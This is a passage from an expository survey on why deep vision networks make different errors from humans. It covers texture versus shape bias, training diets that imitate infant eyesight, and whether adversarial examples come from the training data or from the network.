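Difficulty matters as well. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that the usual settings for distortions have no common scale. Nobody can say which amount of blur equals which amount of noise. Their solution is to define difficulty by how far people's accuracy falls. For each distortion at each strength they computed

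Δ = (*l*_d − *l*_u) / *s*_u

where *l*_d is people's average accuracy on the distorted images, *l*_u is their average on undistorted ones, and *s*_u is the spread of the undistorted scores. Each accuracy *a* first becomes log(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches out the scale near 100%. Undistorted images averaged 2.14 on this scale, or about 89% correct, with a spread of 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 50%, which is 0 on the scale, would score −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6.

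Clustering these scores produced four groups: nearly undistorted, mildly difficult, severely difficult and hopeless. Xu and colleagues left out the hopeless group, where people only guess, because nobody's errors are informative there. They then scored 31 models by averaging error consistency with how often two observers who both get an image wrong choose the same wrong label. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

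Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on the mildly difficult images, but less human-like errors on the severely difficult ones. Under heavy blur or noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on images and text did well at both levels. An average over all distortions would hide this reversal, so a claim such as "transformers err more like people" needs to specify the level of difficulty.

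Models within a family also tended to be more human-like on the same distortions, and this similarity was stronger on the hard images. All of the convolutional networks and most of the transformers had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which suggests that architecture is the reason. However, Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether training also plays a role. Image–text models built around a convolutional network were more human-like on mild distortions than on severe ones, as ordinary convolutional networks were, which also favours architecture.

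No model in any family came near the level at which people agree with each other.

### Which way the mistakes run

Mistakes can also have a direction. An observer may often call cats dogs and rarely call dogs cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, studied this one-sidedness using about 83,000 human answers on twelve kinds of distortion. Let *C*_ij be the share of pictures of category *i* that an observer labels as *j*. Sixteen categories form 120 pairs, and two numbers summarise them:

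- **Breadth** is the share of pairs for which *C*_ij and *C*_ji differ at all.
- **Strength** is the average size of |*C*_ij − *C*_ji| among the pairs that differ.

If an observer labels 10% of cats as dogs and 4% of dogs as cats, that pair counts towards breadth, and its difference of 0.06 goes into the average for strength.

People's mistakes were broad and weak (breadth 0.71, strength 0.04), while networks' mistakes were narrower and much stronger (0.54 and 0.14). Networks tend to misclassify many different categories as the same few, and those few change with the distortion. ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" under one kind of distortion, "bottle", "chair" and "clock" when the images kept only fine detail, and "dog" and "keyboard" under noise. On average, a network's three most common wrong answers made up 63% of its errors, against 41% for people.

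Caglar and colleagues also examined networks whose training had included distorted images. Two of these training regimes brought the networks' overall one-sidedness into the human range. The strength of the bias fell to 0.03, slightly below the human level, while its breadth stayed at 0.50 to 0.58. The bias was therefore both narrow and weak, a pattern found in neither people nor ordinary networks. These networks were also more accurate than people on the distorted images, so they had fewer mistakes to spread around. Still, the change in training had cut the strength of the bias to a fraction of its usual size.

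The comparison then widened to 15 newer models in six families, including transformers, CLIP, self-supervised networks and networks trained on very large collections. Every family made narrower and stronger mistakes than people did. Even CLIP and several other models with the highest error consistency had a combined breadth of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people.

I'm somewhat suspicious of the breadth figures because breadth counts any difference, however small, and so rises with the number of answers. In this wider comparison, people had supplied about 308 answers per category and each model only about 77. When Caglar and colleagues cut the pooled human answers in their main dataset to the number a single person had given, breadth fell to about 0.33, matching that of individual people. I think the strength result is safer. Every individual person had a strength between 0.024 and 0.043,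 while the ordinary networks tested on the same images ranged from 0.12 to 0.15.

The paper interprets these patterns as signs of different inductive biases and links them to how well an observer preserves information about categories as images get worse. In simulations with accuracy held equal, observers with broad, weak mistakes preserved more information than those with concentrated ones. In the real data, most of the link between one-sided mistakes and preserving information disappeared after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They trained no models, so the study can't show whether a given bias came from a network's design or its training data.

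### What a gap in every family can show

The gap between networks and people appears in every family of networks, and this is hard to interpret for the same reason as the networks' shared preference for texture. It counts against explanations based on a single design feature, such as convolution or the number of layers, but anything the networks have in common could still be the cause. They were all trained on sharp still photographs, but they also all use layers of simple units and gradient descent, and most process an image in a single pass through the layers.

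The similarity between networks is better evidence for diet, because there the designs did vary and the mistakes stayed much the same until the data changed. However, this explains why networks err like each other, and they may err differently from people for another reason. Caglar and colleagues' comparison included ResNet-50s trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the diet that changed errors so much in the direct test. Their mistakes had a breadth of 0.65, higher than most other families, but a strength of 0.055, two and a half times the human figure. Removing texture as a shortcut therefore didn't give these networks a human pattern of mistakes. But they had learned from labelled still images, so the rest of their diet remains a possible cause.

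## Which visual errors disappear when training changes?

Researchers can test the diet explanation by changing a network's training but not its design, then checking whether a known error goes away. They have done this most often with the error of labeling a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues built 1,280 pictures of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a study of convolutional networks (CNNs). They started with photographs of objects and close-ups of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side, and kept only those that all four of their networks recognised. A program then gave each object the texture of a different category. People saw each resulting picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of sixteen categories, after being told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks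 chose from the same sixteen categories.

*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that follow either cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network goes by shape on 20 pictures, by texture on 60 and gives an unrelated answer on another 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and AlexNet, the highest of the four networks, scored 42.9%.

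Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks neglect shape because of their training task. BagNet-9, the network limited to patches nine pixels wide, has the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can classify many of them without using outlines. They therefore trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs restyled as paintings. Its shape bias rose to 81%. It also handled almost every distortion they tried, except blur, better than the ordinary ResNet-50, though it had trained on none of them. But its single best guess was right for only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

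The errors also became more human-like, though by less than the shape bias suggests. Among four networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2020, error consistency with people on the conflict pictures rose from 0.066 at a shape bias of 20.5% to 0.195 at 81.4%. That is still well below the agreement between two people.

### Milder changes to the photographs

People don't grow up seeing objects painted in random styles, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for more natural changes to training. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples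 to do it.

Part of the problem turned out to be a routine step in training. To get more variety out of each photograph, programmers usually cut out a random piece, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it. The piece often shows plenty of fur and no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then went back to random crops and added other alterations one after another:

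| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
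| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first two alterations did not reduce accuracy, but the later ones did. Some loss is expected because texture helps distinguish ImageNet's labels, which include many dog breeds with similar outlines. The choice of training objective and architecture had smaller effects. Replacing convolution with self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate parts of their input, made no substantial difference.

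### Can the shape-bias score be trusted?

Recent critics doubt that the cue-conflict test measures a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture in these pictures fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in area. The texture also contains some shape information, such as bits of contour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

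Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy survived. Smoothing away texture left a ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a coarse 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%. Shuffling a finer 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, left only 28%, while people kept 76%. On this evidence the network relies heavily on small-scale shape, not on texture. With a modern training recipe that used stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, ResNet-50 kept 62% on the 6 × 6 test. So Burgert and colleagues dispute the texture explanation but agree that better training shrinks the error. Some other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, depended strongly on local shape even with modern recipes.

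In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the shape-bias formula because it gives the same score to a network that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% as to one that gets them right on 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to read. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures, their answers agreed fairly well for shape (0.73 on a version of kappa for many raters) but poorly for texture (0.29). People may have favored shape partly because they couldn't make out some of the textures.

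A network's shape bias score can change without any change to the network. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 80% for CLIP when one phrase described each category and 57% when eighty phrases did. A rise in shape bias is therefore much more convincing if other tests of shape also improve.

### A diet modelled on infant eyesight

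Lu and colleagues ran several such tests on networks that start out with poor sight. They used published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to build a "developmental visual diet", a program that alters each training image according to the network's simulated age. Calling this a diet is debatable, because infants see poorly partly because their eyes and brains are immature, but only the network's input changes.

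The program handles sharpness by blurring. The width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · *w* / (100 · *x*)

where *w* is the width of the image and *x* is visual acuity written as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, that acuity gives a blur of about 9 pixels, while normal adult acuity gives 0.3, which is hardly visible.

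For contrast, the program splits the image into waves, from broad ones that carry large patches of light and dark to fine ones that carry detail, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

*T* = *P*_max · β · (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

Here *P*_max is the power of the strongest wave, *t* is the simulated age in months, and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how much a newborn misses, and λ sets how quickly this improves. With β at 0.0001, a newborn with *C* near 0 loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. As *C* approaches 1, the threshold falls toward zero and the whole image remains.

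Training adjusts colour by adding (1 − *S*) times the grey version of the image to *S* times the colour version, with *S* rising from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. The network ages by a fixed number of months after each pass through the training images. All the tests use sharp, full-colour images.

Lu and colleagues tried many training settings on a small collection of photographs, then used three of them on EcoSet, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The setting that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced setting reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The setting that favoured shape reached 0.90, the same as four-year-old children. So changing the training removed a large part of the texture preference without reducing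 accuracy, but removing more of it lowered accuracy.

The networks also improved on tests that involve no conflict between shape and texture:

- **Hidden shapes.** One benchmark hides outlines, such as a teapot or a cat, in the layout of scenes such as forests and clouds. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures. With the shape-favouring diet it named 36.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures managed only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias.
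- **Corrupted images.** Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, rain and heavy compression. At high severity the developmental networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality.
- **Adversarial attacks.** Under the strongest version of an attack that follows the network's own slopes to find a harmful change, accuracy was 39% instead of 11%.

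Two of these results need some discounting. GPT-4o found only 15.2% of the hidden shapes, and Lu and colleagues say the chatbots were prompted to spot the shape. But the prompt they print told the chatbots only to pick the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a chatbot that named the scene may still have seen the shape. The attacks were also weak, allowing changes of at most 0.001, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 that Lu and colleagues used to train their toughest adversarially trained network.

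As a control, Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages, so that the network got the same mixture of poor and good images in random order. It relied on shape less often than with the proper order, especially in the middle and later stages of training. Ordinary augmentation, which mixes altered and unaltered images throughout training, therefore doesn't capture the whole effect.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three factors. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three factors and 0.34 for none. Sharpness alone gave 0.41, and sharpness with colour gave 0.44. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur, which now looks like a minor factor. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly carry texture with little coherent shape, so deleting the weak ones leaves the outline as the best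 available clue. Each condition rests on a single trained network, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.44 may be due to chance, though the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is probably too large to be.

Shape bias also rose substantially in all eight designs tested besides ResNet-50 (six convolutional networks and two transformers), and the same pattern held for networks trained without labels. A separate project, *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), likewise reports better accuracy on distorted images from networks that had not trained on them.

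### Human maps and image generators

Researchers can also train a network to use the parts of a picture that people use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with people on which parts of a picture matter and how they contribute to the answer. The more accurate networks matched people less well, a trade-off that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports in three separate datasets, including ClickMe. Fel and colleagues then added training on maps of the regions people consider important, a method they call harmonisation. This made the networks both more accurate and closer to human strategies, so the trade-off is not built into their designs.

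Jaini and colleagues instead changed the task, using models that generate pictures from text to classify pictures. To classify a picture of a dog with the texture of a clock, for example, the procedure adds random noise to it, then has the model remove the noise once for each category, guided by a phrase such as "a bad photo of a dog". The model's answer is the category whose result is closest to the original. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99% on this test and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, a generator that doesn't work by removing noise, had 92%. Individual people range from 92% to 99%.

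Imagen's error consistency with people was also higher across the 17 sets of altered images, at 0.31 compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.21 for ResNet-50. But generators like Imagen differ from ordinary classifiers in their design, data, objective and way of answering, so their scores can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

To test one possible cause, Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with the kind of noise that image generators learn to remove. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. When they also added noise to the test pictures, shape bias rose further, to 78%, but error consistency fell to 0.18, and accuracy on the altered images fell from 0.56 to 0.43. A network's shape bias can therefore become more like people's while its mistakes become less like theirs.

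### Failures that carried over

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained separate copies of a ResNet-50 on different distortions. Each copy beat people on the distortion it had trained on. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. The two noises look much alike to people. A network trained on every distortion except one of these noises reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

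Caglar and colleagues reanalysed networks from this project and found that the mistakes of one group of distortion-trained networks remained more one-sided than people's, although the group was about as accurate as people.

The people in the 2018 study had never seen most of these distortions, so their success shows that a visual system can handle new ones. But they had spent their lives looking through rain, dusk and dirty windows, while each network was trained on clean photographs or one artificial kind of distortion.

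Vision models have since been trained on much larger image collections. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that collections gathered from the web already contain blur, noise and compression, so models may do well on the old distortions because they saw them in training. The paper introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with overlapping stars and squares. Nineteen people and 58 vision models sorted the distorted images into sixteen categories. The models varied widely, but the best matched or beat the best people. So vision models no longer all fail on unfamiliar distortions, though training may not be the only reason, because these models also differ from the 2018 networks in design.

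Adversarial training, which feeds a network pictures changed on purpose to fool it, protects poorly against other kinds of change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 80.2% to 62.9% and an ordinary network's from 92.6% to 75.4%, a drop of about 17 percentage points for each. So adversarial training didn't cause the weakness to rotation on these photographs, but it didn't reduce it either. It did do harm on handwritten digits, where a search for the worst combination of rotation and shift left an ordinary network with 26% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 1.2%.

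Networks handle rotated and shifted pictures better when they train on them. On ImageNet, an ordinary network got 31% right when each test picture was rotated and shifted in the way hardest for the network. Engstrom and colleagues then made ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each training picture and trained the network on the hardest one, which raised the figure to 53%.

Lu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern with noise. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks like those in their training, but under noise that turns random pixels black or white, they were only about half as accurate as networks trained on the developmental diet.

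Some visual errors may come from the task rather than the network. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that resisting small pixel changes conflicts with resisting shifts in a simplified task with two possible answers. In this task, one feature at a particular spot in the picture is a strong clue, and many others scattered around it are faint clues. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands small changes to every pixel, but a shift can hide that clue among the others. A classifier that ignores that spot and adds up the faint clues withstands the shift, but tiny changes to all of them together can overturn its answer. A different architecture would face the same conflict because it comes from the task.

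On real photographs, it may be possible for a network to handle both small pixel changes and small rotations, since people cope with both. Networks don't yet do this as well. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that the best method of training against both did worse than networks specialised for one in nearly every setting.

### What does removing an error prove?

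If a ResNet-50 makes an error after one kind of training but not after another, its architecture alone doesn't cause the error. The texture experiments firmly establish this because they changed the training images while keeping the architecture and learning rule the same. They refute the claim that convolutional networks must classify images by texture.

Even if changing the training diet removes an error, the old diet alone may not have been enough to produce it. Children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is part of most proteins, so an ordinary diet damages their brains. A special diet from birth largely prevents the damage. But most children thrive on an ordinary diet, so the damage requires both the diet and the unusual metabolism.

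Texture errors could work in the same way. Ordinary photographs allow a learner to rely on either shape or texture, and a network relies on texture. A human visual system trained on the same photographs might rely on shape and so avoid the error. In that case both explanations would be partly right, since the error would depend on the network's own bias toward texture, and training on different pictures would remove it.

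It also matters how a training change removes an error. Harmonisation supplies human judgments about where to look, so its success shows that a network can learn a human strategy from people, but not that it would find that strategy by seeing what people see. Restyled pictures make texture useless, so almost any learner would turn to shape. The developmental diet is better evidence that upbringing explains the human habit, because it keeps the same labels and only imitates the order in which human sight improves. But the network still learns from labelled photographs that don't move, unlike infants.

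Removing an error by changing the training is stronger evidence than failing to remove it, because no experimenter can try every possible training diet. The networks that failed to generalize from one type of noise to another had been trained in only a few ways. The strong results on Li and colleagues' new distortions are a reason not to treat an early failure as a limit of the architecture.

None of these experiments tests a person raised on a network's training images. The closest human evidence Lu and colleagues mention is from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image are arranged, even after surgery. Human vision therefore also depends on early input. But cataracts deprive a baby of nearly all detailed sight, so these children can't show how growing up on sharp photographs would affect vision.

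## Do adversarial examples come from the data or the network?

Several experiments trace many adversarial errors to the training photographs, although the errors look like strong evidence for an alien design. An adversarial example usually looks just like the photograph it came from, but the network still gets it wrong. This is more surprising than an error on a cat in elephant skin, which looks odd to people too. The errors seem alien because no upbringing seems able to make a person call an ordinary picture of a dog a lorry.

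### How to make an adversarial example

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Calculus yields a slope for every pixel as easily as for every weight, and the slopes tell the attacker which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats a small step many times:

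*x* ← Π[ *x* + α · sign(∂L/∂*x*) ]

Here *x* is the picture, α is the step size, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope. Π pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. A common limit is 8/255, which is 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "lorry", an attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

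Adversarial attacks nearly always work against a network with ordinary training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist such attacks, lists one ordinary network for comparison. That network classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255.

### How faint clues add up

One explanation is that the attacks exploit real clues that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two possible labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if its number tends to have the same sign as the label:

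E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E means the average over the data. A useful feature is *robust* if it still points the right way after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures but fails the second test for every γ ≥ 0. This means an attacker can alter the pictures so that the feature points, on average, to the wrong label.

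An invented example shows how much damage such features can do. Suppose each picture has 10,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted 0.03 towards the right label. If the features follow a bell curve, the sign of any one of them gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same 0.03 shift, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the right side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

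Now an attacker moves every feature by 0.06 against the label. That is 6% of one feature's standard deviation, so no single change stands out. But the average is then 0.03 in the wrong direction and gives the correct label 0.13% of the time.

Suppose the pictures also contain one strong clue, such as an animal's outline, which leans 2 towards the right label and also has variance 1. A learner using only this clue is right 97.7% of the time, and moving the clue by 0.06 lowers that only to 97.4%. But training rewards accuracy, and the most accurate learner uses all the clues, weighting each by how far it leans. That learner is right 99.98% of the time on ordinary pictures and about 8% of the time after the attack. It used the outline, but nothing in its objective discouraged it from relying on the faint clues as well.

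Adversarial training discourages a network from using clues that an attacker can reverse, because it replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture.

### A dataset without the faint clues

Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by changing the photographs. In the first experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the first. They then gave the adjusted picture the first photograph's label. Because the starting picture was chosen at random, whatever remained of it did not help predict the label.

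An ordinary network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures did well on normal test photographs and withstood many attacks. When Ilyas and colleagues used a non-robust network as the filter instead, the trained network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Both results held when the trained network had a different architecture from the filter. A network's usual fragility therefore depends partly on its training pictures, not only on its design and training method.

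How far the cure goes depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with these results:

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Changes up to 3/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Filtered photographs, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
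| Ordinary photographs, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on filtered photographs makes a network much more robust to small changes but hardly more robust to larger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained this way had gone back to using noise-like, non-robust features. They conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. This supports the view that adversarial examples come from the network. The filter also came from an adversarially trained network, so the filtered data already contained information about which changes to ignore.

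### A dataset that looks mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset in which only the faint clues matched the labels. They took a photograph, say of a dog, chose a wrong label such as "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as "cat". They then labeled the picture "cat". To a person, the dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

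With randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

In the random version, the attack may add a little visible evidence for the target category. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made a second version in which all pictures from a category received the same wrong label, so that all dogs might become "cat". A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network trained on them scored 43.7% on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on those from the simplified ImageNet. It must have relied on patterns that people can't see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

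This experiment is good evidence that much adversarial vulnerability comes from the training diet, meaning the photographs together with an objective that rewards any accurate clue. It doesn't explain why people are less vulnerable. People look at the same kinds of photographs but seem to use these patterns much less, if at all. The reason could be the limits of human eyes, the design of the brain, or a childhood spent doing things other than labelling pictures.

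### Attacks that carry no useful clue

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use such clues. He trained one ResNet18 as the target and ten more with different random starting weights. He searched for changes that would push the target towards a wrong label while keeping the other ten on the right one. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as standard attacks (99.6%). On a freshly trained ResNet18, the standard attacks produced the intended wrong label 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

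Nakkiran also used his attacks to make a mislabelled dataset like the one with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on it got only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 23.7% for standard attacks in the same set-up. Nakkiran's network gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned the visible content under the wrong names, so his attacks had added nothing useful.

He then built a problem with no faint clues in it. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the examples changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data.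 It became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, which forced its answers to change abruptly between very similar pictures.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that attacks can exploit bugs, but argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough as long as useful non-robust features exist. They also denied that the dataset is the only cause and suggested that perhaps only certain architectures can learn some of these features. They noted that networks trained on the black and white pictures became vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting. So the data contributed even to Nakkiran's bug, though through wrong labels rather than faint clues.

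Nakkiran's objection to the definitions is harder to answer. He argues that every dataset has non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because any robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all natural pictures. The definition therefore can't distinguish one dataset from another. Another commenter, Gabriel Goh, had pointed out that the definition admits similar features, and Engstrom and colleagues replied to him that their experiments establish more than the definition does. If their network had learned such artificial counterparts from the mislabelled dataset, it would have failed on real photographs, but it didn't.

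### Sorting attacks into the two kinds

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starts and recorded how much each attack changed the copies' answers. They then divided that change by the usual difference between clean pictures of the two categories to get a score. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture really belonged to another category, which suggests that the attack altered a feature they all learned.

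For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10 when pixels could change by at most 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore explain most of the successful attacks at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. But the attacks at 1/255 did the least damage, and the network still classified 66.5% of the attacked pictures correctly.

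The two kinds also respond differently to other changes. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour shifts to attacked pictures. About 95% of the pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong label, while about 86% of those from attacks built in Nakkiran's way were classified correctly again. Training a network towards weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss greatly reduced the number of bugs but did not make the learned features any more robust.

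A bug of this sort is specific to an individual trained network, since another network with the same architecture and training usually doesn't share it. Where the bug lies depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. It therefore gives little support to the idea that the design of networks makes them see the world in a particular alien way.

### Are the faint clues real features of objects?

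A feature that really describes an object should help with more than one task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Using networks trained on labels, they extracted one dataset with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They then trained networks on each dataset with four objectives: ordinary labelling, contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise from a picture. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with normal photographs.

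On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 0.791 of their value under every objective. The non-robust features worked well for labelling, but their value fell to 0.307 under their worst objective. Non-robust features extracted from networks with the other three objectives didn't carry over well either. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular objective, much like an invisible mark added to every picture of a category.

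This puts more weight on the objective and less on the photographs alone, though both belong to the training diet. Someone who had to name flashing photographs to earn food might pick up different faint clues from someone who had to predict what comes next. But nobody knows whether human eyes could pick up such clues under any objective.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns people use, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat. An attacker can alter such a part without visibly changing the animal. The paper describes these non-robust features as *entangled* with robust ones, rather than as accidents of the dataset.

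To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled data, so that only non-robust features helped, and tested them on pictures in which only robust features were informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored no better than chance. They scored 21 to 23% on the CIFAR-10 versions filtered through robust networks, where chance is 10%, and 24 to 31% on a nine-category version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. In a stricter version of the test, where every picture in a category got the same wrong label, the CIFAR-10 scores fell to 11 to 14%. The two kinds of feature seem to be entangled, but these results don't explain most of the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs.

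### Packing many features into few units

A different account starts inside the network. A layer has a limited number of units, and each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activity across those units. If there are more features than units, some directions have to overlap. *Superposition* is the name for this packing. When the network reads off feature *j*, it gets

*a*_j + Σ *a*_i (**v**_i · **v**_j), summed over all other features *i*

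where *a*_j is how strongly the feature is really present and **v**_i · **v**_j is the overlap between two directions. On natural pictures few features are active at once, so the second part stays small. An attacker can make it large by nudging many features together. If 99 other features each overlap the target by 0.1 and the attacker moves each of them by 0.05, the reading shifts by about 0.5. The arithmetic resembles the example of the 10,000 faint clues, except that here the nudged features need not say anything about the label.

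*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled in tiny networks as they began to pack in more features than they had units. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built small networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 units, and varied the packing by changing how often each feature occurred. More packing generally brought more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced the packing. ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet also seemed less packed when their adversarial training was stronger. Nobody can measure packing directly in a network of that size, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it from how accurately a second network could break the activity down into separate features.

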